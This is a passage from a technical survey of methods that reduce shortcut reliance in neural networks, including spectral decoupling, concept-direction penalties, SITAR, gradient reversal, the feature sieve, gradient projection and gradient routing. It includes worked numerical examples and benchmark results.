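Defenders of these methods have responses to this problem, but none solves it. Ahn and colleagues restrict their claims to datasets without noisy labels. Liu and colleagues note that Just Train Twice becomes ERM when the extra weight is set to 1, so tuning with a large enough validation set should keep it from doing worse than ERM. This limits the damage from noisy labels if the validation labels are clean. A cap on the weights, like the one Do and colleagues use, limits the effect of any one incorrect label.

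Zhao and colleagues adapt techniques from research on noisy labels to identify conflicting examples more accurately. They train two biased networks and update them on examples that both classify confidently. If only one network is confident about an example, they reverse that network's training on it because they suspect it has memorised the example. This makes both networks more dependent on the shortcut, but both can still be unconfident about a mislabelled example, just as they are about a conflicting one.

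Fazla and Hashemi's two scores could in principle separate mislabelled images from conflicting ones. A clearly visible waterbird in a forest should be hard for the shortcut network and easy for the core network, while a mislabelled bird should be hard for both. But their procedure selects at random from the examples that are hard for the shortcut network, so it would admit mislabelled images too.

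## The case for making the network less sensitive to shortcut features

Researchers who favour gradient modulation attribute shortcut reliance to the way gradient descent divides learning among features. The training data usually contain the core feature too, but the network learns too little of it. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates this with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book could reach zero training error either by learning chess or by following the arrows. The paper argues that learning to follow the arrows is harmful only because it leaves no training error for learning chess to reduce. The remedy is therefore to hold back the feature the network has already learned or to make the output less sensitive to it.

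Making the network less sensitive to a shortcut can work even when the shortcut never conflicts with the label in the training data. Pal and colleagues stress this advantage for medical images pooled from several hospitals. Suppose the shortcut agreed with the label in all two hundred examples. The probability of the label given the shortcut would then be 1 for every example, so all the importance weights would be equal and reweighting would be the same as ERM. With the sensitivity penalty λ·a², the core feature would still determine the predictions for any λ above about 0.10, a threshold that is 0.07 when ten examples conflict.

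Changing the training procedure can also change how much a network relies on each feature, even when the data stay the same. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, model training as a competition between a part of the network that detects the shortcut and a part that detects the core feature. In their analysis, the shortcut part is ahead early in training. After that, gradient descent on the full dataset mainly trains the shortcut part, while descent on small random batches mainly trains the core part. In their experiments on coloured digits, smaller batches reduced shortcut reliance, which is consistent with this analysis. The theory assumes that the two parts already exist and are separate, which is a strong assumption about a real network.

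### Gradient starvation

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient from one example depends on how well the network already fits it. If the network gives the correct label probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score has size 1 − p. This factor scales the example's gradient through every feature. Once the shortcut has raised p from 0.5 to 0.99, the core feature in the same image receives 2% of the gradient it received at the start.

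In the two hundred examples, the initial pull on the core feature was 0.30. If the network had first learned the shortcut alone, with a = ln 19 and b = 0, the pull would be only 0.057, and half of that would come from the ten conflicting examples. Starvation only delays learning here, because the shortcut cannot fit every example, so some gradient always remains and b still reaches ln 4. If the shortcut agreed with the label every time, a would grow without limit and b would settle at ln 2, half its previous value.

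*Gradient Starvation* demonstrates the effect on two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, one per class. When no straight line separates the crescents, a small network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line just separates them, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

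The paper's theory covers very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of the parameters. Let M_i = y_i · f(x_i) be the margin of example i, which is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the network's confidence. Let r_i = 1 − p_i, the gradient factor described above. A standard matrix decomposition splits the gradients of the margins into perpendicular features. Feature j has a strength d_j and appears in example i with weight u_ij, and the network's response to it is ρ_j = Σ_i u_ij · M_i. With weight decay, which adds (λ/2)·‖θ‖² to the loss, training ends where

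ρ_j = (d_j² / λ) · Σ_i u_ij · r_i

The sum is the signal left for learning feature j. A strong feature raises the margins of the examples that contain it, which lowers their r_i and leaves less signal for the other features in those examples. In the paper, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. The paper proves that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when the two occur mostly in different examples but overlap slightly.

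The interaction is also visible in the equation for how r_i changes:

dr_i/dt = η · [ln((1 − r_i)/r_i) − (1/λ) · Σ_k K_ik · r_k], where K_ik = Σ_j d_j² · u_ij · u_kj

The first term in the brackets is the margin corresponding to r_i, and the second is the margin the current parameters would produce. The two are equal when training ends. K_ik links any two examples that share a feature, and the link is strongest for strong features, so fitting one example changes what the network learns from the others.

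This equation describes a reformulated problem, which has the same endpoint as ordinary training but may reach it by a different path. The theorem is also about the endpoint, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that *Gradient Starvation* does not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. The 2026 paper still uses starvation to explain its own finding that networks classifying textures often learn from a few coarse patterns, even though the many fine ones predict the label better.

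Starvation can also be useful. If the strong feature still predicts the label in use, ignoring weaker ones may protect the network from overfitting.

### Spectral decoupling

The remedy in *Gradient Starvation* is to replace weight decay with a penalty on the network's scores, or logits. The paper calls this spectral decoupling. The loss becomes

Σ_i ln(1 + e^(−M_i)) + (λ/2) · Σ_i f(x_i)²

A network can reduce its loss on a partly learned example by relying more on a feature it already uses or by learning another one. Relying more on the familiar feature also raises the scores of every other example that contains it, and the penalty makes those high scores costly. The equation for r_i becomes

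dr_i/dt = η · [ln((1 − r_i)/r_i) − r_i/λ]

Each example's margin, M = r/λ, does not depend on the other examples, so every example ends with the same r and the same margin. With λ = 0.1, for instance, the margin is about 1.6 and the network gives each correct label a probability of about 84%. The response to feature j is then M · Σ_i u_ij, which does not depend on the strength of any feature.

The guarantee holds only for a wide network that can set its output on each training example separately. Even then, the shortcut remains, because a feature that agrees with the label in nearly every example has a large Σ_i u_ij and still gets a large response.

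Spectral decoupling fails on the two hundred examples at every penalty strength. In the 46 examples where the two features disagree, the score is either a − b or its negative. The penalty depends only on the size of that score, while the loss also depends on its sign. The shortcut gives the correct sign in 38 of the 46, so it still decides the prediction.

On ColorMNIST, spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a greyscale network. The network had still learned colour. On images with only the misleading colours and no digits, it scored 9.4%, the same as ERM, but was much less confident. The shapes of the digits, when present, could therefore outweigh the colour.

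This result is hard to explain by the penalty alone. Colour matches the label in 85% of the combined training data, while the digit matches it in only 75%, so by the same argument as for the two hundred examples, minimising the penalised loss over colour and digit would favour colour. The trained network scored only 70.0% on its training data, below the 85% that a rule based on colour would score, so it had evidently not reached the minimum. The result therefore probably also depends on other training settings, which the researchers tuned on the test environment for every method they compared.

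*Gradient Starvation* reports that worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The experiment used a modified penalty, (λ/2)·(f − γ)², with λ and γ tuned separately for each class. Separate settings may also help offset the rarity of blond hair, a problem unrelated to starvation. The penalty also helped on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, where accuracy on images altered to fool the network rose from 30.1% to 67.7% with no loss on the original images.

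In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also tested spectral decoupling with separate settings for each class. They chose the settings either by worst-group accuracy on validation data or by accuracy averaged over classes, which requires no group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs.

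| Method | Group labels for tuning | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Yes | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Just Train Twice | Yes | 75.2 | 71.7 | 69.9 |
| Spectral decoupling | Yes | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| ERM | No | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 53.3 | 71.7 | 53.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 70.3 | 78.7 | 67.8 |

Spectral decoupling did best without group labels, but these ERM baselines are weak. Idrissi and colleagues' ERM network scored 85.5% on Waterbirds, higher than any result in the table. Puli and colleagues suggest that tuning matters so much because a high learning rate with strong weight decay keeps margins from growing, which may have some of the effect of a penalty on the scores. On CelebA, changing those two settings alone moved ERM's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points.

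### Margins explain only part of the preference

Puli and colleagues dispute the starvation explanation. They built a task where one input coordinate equals the label exactly. A second coordinate, the shortcut, is ten times larger and agrees with the label 90% of the time. The other 298 contain random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples fitted all of them, but scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut to fit most training examples and memorised the noise in the rest.

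Puli and colleagues attribute the model's reliance on the shortcut to margins. When a linear model can fit all the data, gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards the classifier with the smallest parameters that give every example a margin of at least 1. The shortcut coordinate is large, so a small coefficient on it produces a large margin. Requiring equal margins changes the solution. They prove that, when there are fewer coordinates than examples, only the coordinate that equals the label can give every example the same margin. Spectral decoupling, which pushes margins towards equality, repaired the model. They conclude that starvation cannot be the reason, because the task violates an assumption behind the starvation theorem.

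Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that controlling margins does not always prevent a network from relying on shortcuts. They analysed linear networks on data that form clusters, most of them in regions where the shortcut agrees with the label. They proved that, as the spectral decoupling penalty grows, the relative weights of the features approach those of a network trained on squared error, which pulls every score towards +1 or −1. Such a network can still favour the shortcut.

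Their formula shows what this preference depends on. Suppose the cluster centres are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, and the data spread around each centre with variance σ² in every direction. A network trained on squared error then gives the direction of a cluster containing a share π of the data a weight of size

π / (σ² + π)

If a cluster where the shortcut is right holds 47.5% of the data and a conflicting cluster holds 2.5%, a variance of 0.1 gives them weights of 0.83 and 0.20. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.96, so the preference for the larger cluster almost disappears. The network also learns the larger cluster's direction faster, by a factor of 4.6 when the variance is 0.1.

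The two results are compatible. In Puli and colleagues' task, one coordinate has no spread within a class, so a linear model can produce equal margins from it alone. Lim and colleagues argue that real data vary considerably within each cluster, and they observed the same tilt towards larger clusters in a small nonlinear network. Their proofs cover only linear networks and idealised clusters, but they give a reason to doubt that a penalty will reliably suppress the shortcut if it does not distinguish the shortcut from other features.

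### Penalising a known direction

If someone knows what the shortcut is, the penalty can target it directly. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, do this for a network that has already learned a shortcut. They choose a layer and find the direction h in which its activations change when the shortcut is present, known as a concept activation vector. Then they briefly retrain the later layers with an added penalty,

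(∇_a f · h)²

where a is the vector of activations and f is the output. The expression in brackets measures how fast the output changes as the activations move along h. For the two hundred examples, it is simply the coefficient a from that example, so this is the same penalty as λ·a². Dreyer and colleagues freeze the chosen layer and everything below it, because h would otherwise stop pointing in the shortcut's direction as the layer changed.

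The usual way to find the concept's direction h is to train a linear classifier to separate activations with the concept from those without it, and use the classifier's weights as h. These weights give the best direction for detecting the concept, which differs from the direction in which activations change when the concept appears. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) attributes the difference to distractors, which are signals unrelated to the concept that a classifier uses to cancel noise.

 

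A two-neuron example shows the problem. Let t be 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let n be an unrelated signal. Suppose the first neuron's activation is t + n and the second's is n. Subtracting the second from the first recovers t exactly, so a classifier learns the direction (1, −1). But adding the concept changes only the first neuron, so the true direction is (1, 0). If the network's output is the sum of the two activations, it does not change along (1, −1), so a penalty along that direction has no effect. The output is t + 2n, though, so it still rises by 1 when the concept is added.

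Dreyer and colleagues instead use the covariance between each activation and the concept label:

h = Σ (a(x) − ā) · (t − t̄)

Here ā and t̄ are averages over the labelled examples. In the two-neuron case this gives (1, 0), as long as n is unrelated to t. To test the method on images, researchers added an artefact to each one and recorded how the activations changed. In one network, the covariance vectors had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change, compared with less than 0.6 for vectors from classifiers and other regression methods. Penalties along the covariance vectors also restored more accuracy.

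The covariance method, however, also captures anything that accompanies the concept in the labelled examples. If most images with the artefact belong to one class, h can point partly towards that class's legitimate features, and the penalty will suppress those features too.

**Results.** Dreyer and colleagues added three artificial shortcuts: extra brightness in hand X-rays used to estimate age, a nearly invisible pattern in photographs of skin lesions, and a timestamp in ImageNet photographs. In CelebA, they used a shortcut already in the data, where people with visible collars are less often blond. The table gives accuracy in percent for VGG-16, one of their three architectures. Every image in the "shortcut" test sets contains the shortcut.

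| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, penalised | Shortcut, ordinary | Shortcut, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 78.8 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 77.7 |
| Skin lesions | 76.2 | 74.3 | 34.9 | 57.0 |
| ImageNet | 68.7 | 68.5 | 43.5 | 62.6 |
| CelebA | 93.7 | 93.6 | 82.8 | 92.6 |

The penalty reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly here, but it had a larger effect in other architectures. EfficientNet's accuracy fell by 5.5 points on clean skin-lesion images and 4.6 on CelebA. Dreyer and colleagues expect some loss when the shortcut shares a direction with useful features.

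The penalty can also apply to a single class. In the ImageNet experiment, the timestamp was a shortcut for the tench (a fish), but related features help the network recognise digital clocks. Penalising only the tench output removed the shortcut and preserved accuracy on the classes that use those features. Methods that changed the activations reduced accuracy on those classes. The penalty added about 20% to VGG-16's training time.

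A derivative describes only small changes, so a network could have a small derivative along h at every training image and still respond when a whole timestamp appears.

**Several shortcuts at once.** Suppressing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) addresses this with a two-stage method called GMBM, which requires a label for each known shortcut on every training image. The first stage trains a separate encoder to recognise each shortcut. It adds the encoders' outputs to the main network's representation, giving more weight to the outputs most similar to that representation, and trains the classifier on the sum. This is meant to let the main network concentrate on the core feature, since the encoders already supply the shortcuts.

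The second stage trains the main network without those additions and suppresses any remaining shortcut gradients. For each image, let h be the main representation and b_j the output of the encoder for shortcut j. The method removes the part of b_j that is parallel to h and penalises the loss gradient along the rest:

l_j = b_j − (h · b_j / ‖h‖²) · h

penalty = 0.01 · Σ_j (∇_h L · l_j)²

Dwivedi and colleagues say that this enforces "provable invariance" to the known shortcuts, but they give no theorem, and the formula does not imply one. The formula penalises the gradient of the loss L, whereas Dreyer and colleagues penalise the gradient of the output. With two classes, the loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by 1 − p, the same factor that causes starvation. The penalty squares the gradient, so at p = 0.99 it is 10,000 times smaller than the same penalty on the output. A network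 that confidently fits its training data can therefore depend heavily on a shortcut and incur almost no penalty.

The reported accuracies are nevertheless high. On a digit dataset where digit colour and background colour each matched the label in 99% of training images, GMBM scored 74.6% on balanced test data, compared with 25.5% for ERM and 69.5% for the best alternative. On CelebA, with gender as the label and lipstick and heavy make-up as shortcuts, accuracy on conflicting images rose from 89.1% to 94.5% for lipstick and from 84.7% to 92.0% for make-up. These comparisons test both stages together, so they do not isolate the gradient penalty's contribution.

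### Adding noise to factors that predict the label

Pal and colleagues' method, SITAR, requires no shortcut labels. It leaves the shortcut in the representation and trains the classifier to respond to it less. The representation comes from a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called latent factors, and reconstructs the image from them. For each factor j, the encoder produces a mean μ_j and a spread, and draws z_j from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. The loss adds the reconstruction error to β times a term that keeps these distributions close to a standard normal. A β above 1 encourages the factors to represent separate properties, such as colour and shape.

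Each training step then does the following with a batch of images.

1. It scores each factor by the absolute correlation between its mean and the label, v_j = |corr(μ_j, y)|, and treats the scores as constants when computing gradients.
2. It adds noise in proportion to the scores, z̄_j = z_j + α · v_j · e_j, where e_j is a standard normal random number and α sets the overall strength.
3. It updates the encoder, decoder and classifier together to reduce the β-VAE's loss plus ℓ(f(z̄), y) + λ·‖f(z) − f(z̄)‖².

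The term ℓ(f(z̄), y) rewards correct predictions from the noisy factors. The squared difference, called the consistency loss, penalises any change the noise causes in the classifier's scores. At test time the classifier uses the means without noise.

Pal and colleagues prove that, for small α, the noise acts like a penalty on sensitivity. The noise on factor j is Δ_j = α·v_j·e_j, which has mean zero and variance α²v_j² and is independent across factors.

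For the consistency loss, a first-order approximation is enough. The score for class c changes by about Σ_j Δ_j · ∂f_c/∂z_j. When this is squared and averaged over the noise, the products of different factors vanish. Let J_j be the vector of derivatives of all the class scores with respect to z_j, which is column j of the Jacobian matrix. Summing over classes gives

E‖f(z) − f(z̄)‖² ≈ α² · Σ_j v_j² · ‖J_j‖²

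The prediction loss requires a second-order approximation, because its first-order term averages to zero:

E[ℓ(f(z̄), y)] ≈ ℓ(f(z), y) + (α²/2) · Σ_j v_j² · ∂²ℓ/∂z_j²

Let g_c be the derivative of the loss with respect to the score for class c, and H the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the scores. By the chain rule,

∂²ℓ/∂z_j² = J_jᵀ H J_j + Σ_c g_c · ∂²f_c/∂z_j²

Adding the two parts gives the classifier's approximate loss:

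ℓ(f(z), y) + α² · Σ_j v_j² · [λ·‖J_j‖² + ½·J_jᵀ H J_j + ½·Σ_c g_c · ∂²f_c/∂z_j²]

The first two terms in the brackets penalise sensitivity to factor j, and the third depends on the curvature of the class scores. The coefficient v_j² multiplies all three, so a factor with a correlation of 0.9 gets 81 times the penalty of one with a correlation of 0.1.

The consistency loss accounts for most of the method's effect. For cross-entropy, the term with H is never more than a quarter of ‖J_j‖², and it approaches zero as the network becomes confident. This fits an ablation on ColorMNIST, in which removing the consistency loss returned the method to ERM's performance.

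The third term can have either sign, although Pal and colleagues describe it as a curvature penalty. For the correct class, g_c is negative, so the term lowers the loss when that class's score curves upward. Pal and colleagues chose a smooth activation function for the classifier, arguing that the common ReLU function would remove this term and undermine the targeting. But most of the targeting would remain with ReLU, because the penalty on sensitivity also contains v_j².

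For the two hundred examples, let the two latent factors be the shortcut and the core feature, whose correlations with the label are 0.9 and 0.6. The model is linear, so the consistency loss is exactly λα²·(0.81a² + 0.36b²), where a is the coefficient on the shortcut and b is the coefficient on the core feature. When this is added to the ordinary loss, the core feature decides the predictions once λα² exceeds about 0.33. Under very strong noise, each coefficient becomes inversely proportional to its factor's correlation, so b is 1.5 times a. If both factors received equal noise, the shortcut would decide the predictions at any noise strength.

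The proof holds for any set of numbers v_j, so it does not show that a high score marks a shortcut. Pal and colleagues assume this as their core hypothesis. If the core feature agreed with the label in 98% of the examples, its correlation would be 0.96 and it would receive more noise than the shortcut. ERM would then rely on the core feature, but strong enough noise would make the model rely on the shortcut instead.

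The approximation also holds only for small α. Pal and colleagues set α to 1 in several ColorMNIST experiments where the colour factor's score was about 0.72, so the noise on that factor had a standard deviation of about 0.72. That is not small for a factor that the β-VAE keeps close to a standard normal distribution.

Even where the approximation is accurate, it describes the training loss and does not bound worst-group or out-of-distribution accuracy. A smaller derivative with respect to the shortcut does not guarantee that the classifier has learned the core feature, or that the β-VAE has kept enough of that feature for the classifier to use.

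## The case for blocking or redirecting the updates themselves

A sensitivity penalty is added to the prediction loss, so training will still strengthen the shortcut if doing so lowers the prediction loss by more than it raises the penalty. Some researchers therefore edit the update itself. Deleting the shortcut's part of every update works no matter how much the shortcut would have improved training accuracy.

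The drawback is that an edited update is often not the gradient of any fixed loss. Small gradient steps reduce the loss because they point downhill, but some edited steps don't point downhill. Editing also requires identifying which part of an update belongs to the shortcut, and the methods below differ mainly in how they do that.

### Reversing the gradient

Gradient reversal uses an encoder, which turns the input into a representation z, and two classifiers that read z. One predicts the label, with loss L_y, and the other predicts the shortcut, with loss L_s. Each part has its own update:

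label classifier: θ_y ← θ_y − η · ∂L_y/∂θ_y

shortcut classifier: θ_s ← θ_s − η · ∂L_s/∂θ_s

encoder: θ_e ← θ_e − η · (∂L_y/∂θ_e − λ · ∂L_s/∂θ_e)

The minus sign before λ reverses the gradient, which makes the shortcut harder to read from z. Cloud and colleagues cite similar adversarial schemes from as early as 1992. Gradient reversal requires knowing the shortcut value of every training example, but not where the network stores the shortcut.

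Without a correction, gradient reversal penalises anything that predicts the label, including the core feature. In 154 of the two hundred examples, the core feature has the same value as the shortcut (both are right in 152 and both are wrong in 2). A shortcut classifier that saw only the core feature would therefore be right 77% of the time, and the reversed gradient would push the encoder to weaken that feature too. Giving the conflicting examples a weight of 19 in the shortcut classifier's loss lowers that figure to 50%, which is chance. Training a separate shortcut classifier for each label would also work, because the two features are independent once the label is fixed.

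The sign flip also rewards the encoder for making the shortcut classifier wrong, when the aim is to make it uncertain. An encoder that swapped its codes for land and water would make the classifier mislabel every image without losing any information about the background. The classifier would then learn the swapped codes, and the cycle could repeat.

### The feature sieve

*Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) proposed a method that needs no shortcut labels. It assumes that a network computes simple features in its early layers, and that these features then spread through the later layers and crowd out complex ones. The method attaches a small auxiliary network to an early or middle layer and trains it to predict the label. The auxiliary network can use only features already available at that depth. Training alternates between two steps.

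1. The main network trains as usual, while the auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the chosen layer. The auxiliary network's gradient stops at its own input, so it does not strengthen the features it finds.
2. At regular intervals, training freezes the auxiliary network and updates only the layers below it, using a "forgetting loss". This is the cross-entropy between the auxiliary network's output and a uniform distribution over the n classes.

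The gradient of the forgetting loss with respect to the score for class k is p_k − 1/n. With two classes, its size is 0.49 when the auxiliary network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and it falls to zero at a probability of 0.5. Reversing the ordinary loss would instead give a gradient of size 0.01 at 0.99 and 0.5 at 0.5. The forgetting loss therefore acts most strongly on features from which the auxiliary network can confidently predict the label, and stops acting once the network can no longer predict the label from them.

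Tiwari and Shenoy tested the sieve on training sets without any conflicting examples, so reweighting had none to upweight. One set, CIFAR-MNIST, pairs a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half of the image determines the label, and ordinary networks ignore the photograph. When the digits were randomised at test time, the sieve scored 62.4% and ERM scored 58.1%. When the photographs were randomised instead, the sieve scored 48.9%, about chance, and ERM scored 100%. So the sieve stopped the network from using the digit, but the network learned only a little about the photographs. The method worked much better on coloured digits, where it scored 99.5% with randomised colours, compared with 57.0% for ERM.

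In these tests, the validation data determined which feature the sieve suppressed. Tiwari and Shenoy tuned it on images in which the unwanted feature varied at random. When they randomised the digit instead of the colour, the tuned network relied on colour. They acknowledge that a simple feature is sometimes the best one to use, so they let validation error determine how strongly the sieve acts.

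On photographs of human actions with no conflicting training examples, the sieve scored 65.8% and ERM 35.3%, with settings tuned on held-out training images. But pretraining may explain much of the gap, because the sieve's network started from pretrained weights, and an ERM network that started from self-supervised pretraining scored 60.9%. On CelebA, the sieve raised accuracy on conflicting images from 52.5% to 88.0%, slightly above the 87.2% of the best alternative without shortcut labels. On NICO, a dataset that tests animal recognition in unfamiliar settings, the sieve scored 86.2% and ERM 75.9%, while gradient reversal, at 75.6%, did not improve on ERM.

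### Removing a direction from the update

Projection deletes the part of an update that lies along a chosen direction. For a gradient g and a vector u of length 1,

g' = g − (g·u)·u

The dot product g·u measures how far g points along u, and the result g' is perpendicular to u.

At the first step on the two hundred examples, the pulls on the shortcut and core coefficients were g = (0.45, 0.30). (These are negative gradients, but projection works the same way for either sign.) If u = (1, 0), which is exactly the shortcut's direction, then g·u = 0.45 and g' = (0, 0.30), the same result as masking.

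Now suppose that someone estimates the direction imperfectly, as u = (0.8, 0.6). Then

g·u = 0.8 · 0.45 + 0.6 · 0.30 = 0.54

g' = (0.45 − 0.432, 0.30 − 0.324) = (0.018, −0.024)

The estimated shortcut direction is 37 degrees from the true one but only about 3 degrees from the gradient g, so the projection removes almost all of the update. The little that remains moves the core coefficient the wrong way.

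A theorem in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives conditions under which projection removes most of the shortcut's part of a weight matrix's gradient and little of the rest. The shortcut's part must always point in the same direction, and that direction must have rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row. The rest of the gradient must consist of a mean plus noise spread evenly over all directions, and the mean must be much smaller than the shortcut's part. Projection removes less of the noise as the matrix grows, because one direction is then a smaller share of the whole. The two hundred examples fail the condition on the mean, since the shortcut's pull is only one and a half times the core feature's.

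**Partial projection.** In *EDGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate the biased gradient direction without shortcut labels. They use generalised cross-entropy, the loss Nam and colleagues used to bias a network. It multiplies each example's gradient by p^q, where p is the probability of the correct label. Projecting out the biased gradient disrupted convergence, which Li and colleagues attribute to the useful information it contains.

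For all two hundred examples, p is ½ at the first step, so the biased gradient is the ordinary gradient scaled down. Projecting it out would leave an update of zero, so training would never begin.

EDGE removes only the part of the biased gradient that differs from a compromise between the two gradients. Let g be the ordinary gradient and h the biased one. The method computes

d = g/‖g‖ + h/‖h‖

r = h − (h·d/‖d‖²) · d

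g' = g − α·r

The vector d points halfway between the two gradients, g and h, and r is the part of h perpendicular to d. If g and h point the same way, r is zero and the update does not change.

Suppose the model has already learned the shortcut, with a = ln 19 and b = 0. The ordinary pull is (0, 0.057). With q = 0.7, the biased pull is about (0.040, 0.031). Full projection gives (−0.028, 0.036), while EDGE with α = 0.5 gives (−0.010, 0.062). Both reduce the shortcut's coefficient, but full projection also cuts the pull on the core feature's coefficient by more than a third, while EDGE increases it slightly.

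Li and colleagues tested EDGE on sentence pairs after adding two exclamation marks, mostly to pairs in which the first sentence implied the second. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.5% to 77.4% for the language model RoBERTa, but only from 64.2% to 65.0% for GPT-2. On six natural test sets, no gain exceeded 1.5 points. On Waterbirds, EDGE raised worst-group accuracy from 62.2% to 85.5%, but gradient alignment, the reweighting method of Zhao and colleagues, reached 87.5%. Li and colleagues note that EDGE, unlike gradient alignment, does not need shortcut labels.

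**Projecting out whatever the last network learned.** Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, does not try to identify the shortcut at all. He trains a network to convergence and applies a singular value decomposition to each weight matrix, which ranks the directions in the layer's input by how strongly the layer responds to them. He keeps the top three from each matrix, resets the network and trains it again without them. Each later round adds three more. If the columns of V are the stored directions, the gradient for a weight matrix W becomes

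∇W' = ∇W · (I − VVᵀ)

The same projection applies to W itself, so the layer cannot respond to any stored direction.

On CIFAR-MNIST, the first networks relied entirely on the digit. Swapping the digits for those of the other class raised their error to nearly 100%, while swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs raised the error above 60%. The method used no information about which half of the image mattered, and the training data had no examples in which the digit and the photograph indicated different classes.

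The projection has to account for the matrix's structure. When Yunis treated each gradient as one long vector, the network learned almost nothing about the photographs. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, removing three directions from the flattened gradient takes away only 3 of a million degrees of freedom, and the network can easily work around that. Removing three input directions takes away 3,000 and leaves the layer unable to detect them.

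The benefit did not carry over to larger image models. Yunis trained networks on small ImageNet photographs and tested how well a linear classifier could use their combined representations on another dataset. Networks from successive projection rounds scored 30.4%, compared with 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. He suspects that the later networks rediscovered the same features in a rearranged form. Penalizing similarity between the networks' representations raised the score to 35.7%.

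The procedure also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a core feature. It blocks whatever the previous network used most, so someone still has to decide which round produced the right network. If the core feature is easier to learn than the shortcut, every round after the first makes the network worse.

A direction that correctly captures a shortcut may not keep doing so as training continues. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses a two-layer linear network that continues training after a projection removes the directions encoding a shortcut from its activations. The projection blocks those directions completely, so the network can get around it only by encoding the shortcut elsewhere. The paper finds that, with a linear output layer, strong penalties on the activations or the gradient lead to the same training path as projection, so replacing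 projection with such a penalty would not avoid the problem. One response is to recompute the directions during training.

### Choosing where each example is learned

The methods so far treat a shortcut as something to suppress. Gradient routing lets the network learn an unwanted feature, but confines it to a region that people can delete later. For training example i and a node v in the network, Cloud and colleagues replace the usual backward calculation with

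D_i(v) = Σ_u α_i(v, u) · D_i(u) · ∂u/∂v

where D_i(v) is the modified derivative of the loss with respect to v, the sum covers the nodes u that v feeds into, and α_i(v, u) is the multiplier for example i on the connection from v to u. The user chooses the multipliers in advance, usually one pattern for each category of data.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructs them. Images of 0 to 4 could train only the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only the last 16. A penalty on the size of the numbers encouraged the two halves to specialise. To check the separation, they trained another decoder on the last 16 numbers alone, with the encoding fixed. It reconstructed 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation does not happen by default, because the two sets of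 digits share strokes and curves, and a network trained on only one set can reconstruct the other well.

Routing needs labels for the unwanted data, but Cloud and colleagues found that labelling only some of it can be enough. They report an effect they call absorption, in which the network also comes to use the chosen region for related but unlabelled data. In a simulated task, they trained an agent to move to two kinds of squares and routed the two behaviours to separate modules. Removing one module steered the agent towards the desired squares, even when only 1% of the training data was labelled. They also used routing to remove a topic from what a language model had learned.

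None of these applications is a shortcut benchmark. Routing seems best suited to a shortcut that some examples contain and others lack, such as the metal token on hospital X-rays. Scans with a visible token could train an extra region of the network, which developers would delete before using it. If absorption occurred, that region would also pick up the influence of unlabelled tokens.

It suits Waterbirds less well, because every photograph has a background. Sending the 240 conflicting images to one region and the rest to another would not separate bird from background, since each region would train on images containing both. In the region trained only on conflicting images, the background would predict the label perfectly, but with the usual pairing reversed.

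### Damping the strongest contributors

Alignment-Gated Suppression looks for shortcuts among the neurons that contribute most to a network's confident predictions. Dwivedi, Kalagond and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Internal Alignment Flows for Robust Learning Under Spurious Correlations*, give each connection from neuron j to class k a score on every training example with that label:

e_jk = −p_k · W_jk · φ_j

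Here φ_j is the neuron's activation, W_jk is its weight in the final layer and p_k is the probability the network gives to class k. A more negative score means stronger support for the correct class. A neuron with an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 2 scores −2.7 when the network is 90% confident.

The method averages the scores within each class and smooths them over successive batches. After five epochs, it begins to select the 10% to 20% of neurons with the most negative scores for each class, and shrinks their weights:

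W_jk ← (1 − α·s_jk) · (1 − 0.05·α) · W_jk

The gate s_jk is 1 for a selected connection and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1, ten consecutive selections shrink a weight to about a third of its value, if gradient updates don't rebuild it. An unselected weight would lose only 5%.

By default, this edits the final-layer weights and doesn't change the gradient formula. But the gradient that reaches neuron j passes through W_jk, so a smaller weight also slows learning in the layers below through that neuron, much like lowering m_j for one class.

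The method needs no shortcut labels for training and adds less than 5% to training time. Dwivedi, Kalagond and colleagues report better worst-group accuracy and calibration than ERM, and results competitive with other leading methods on datasets including Waterbirds and CelebA. (Calibration is the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right.)

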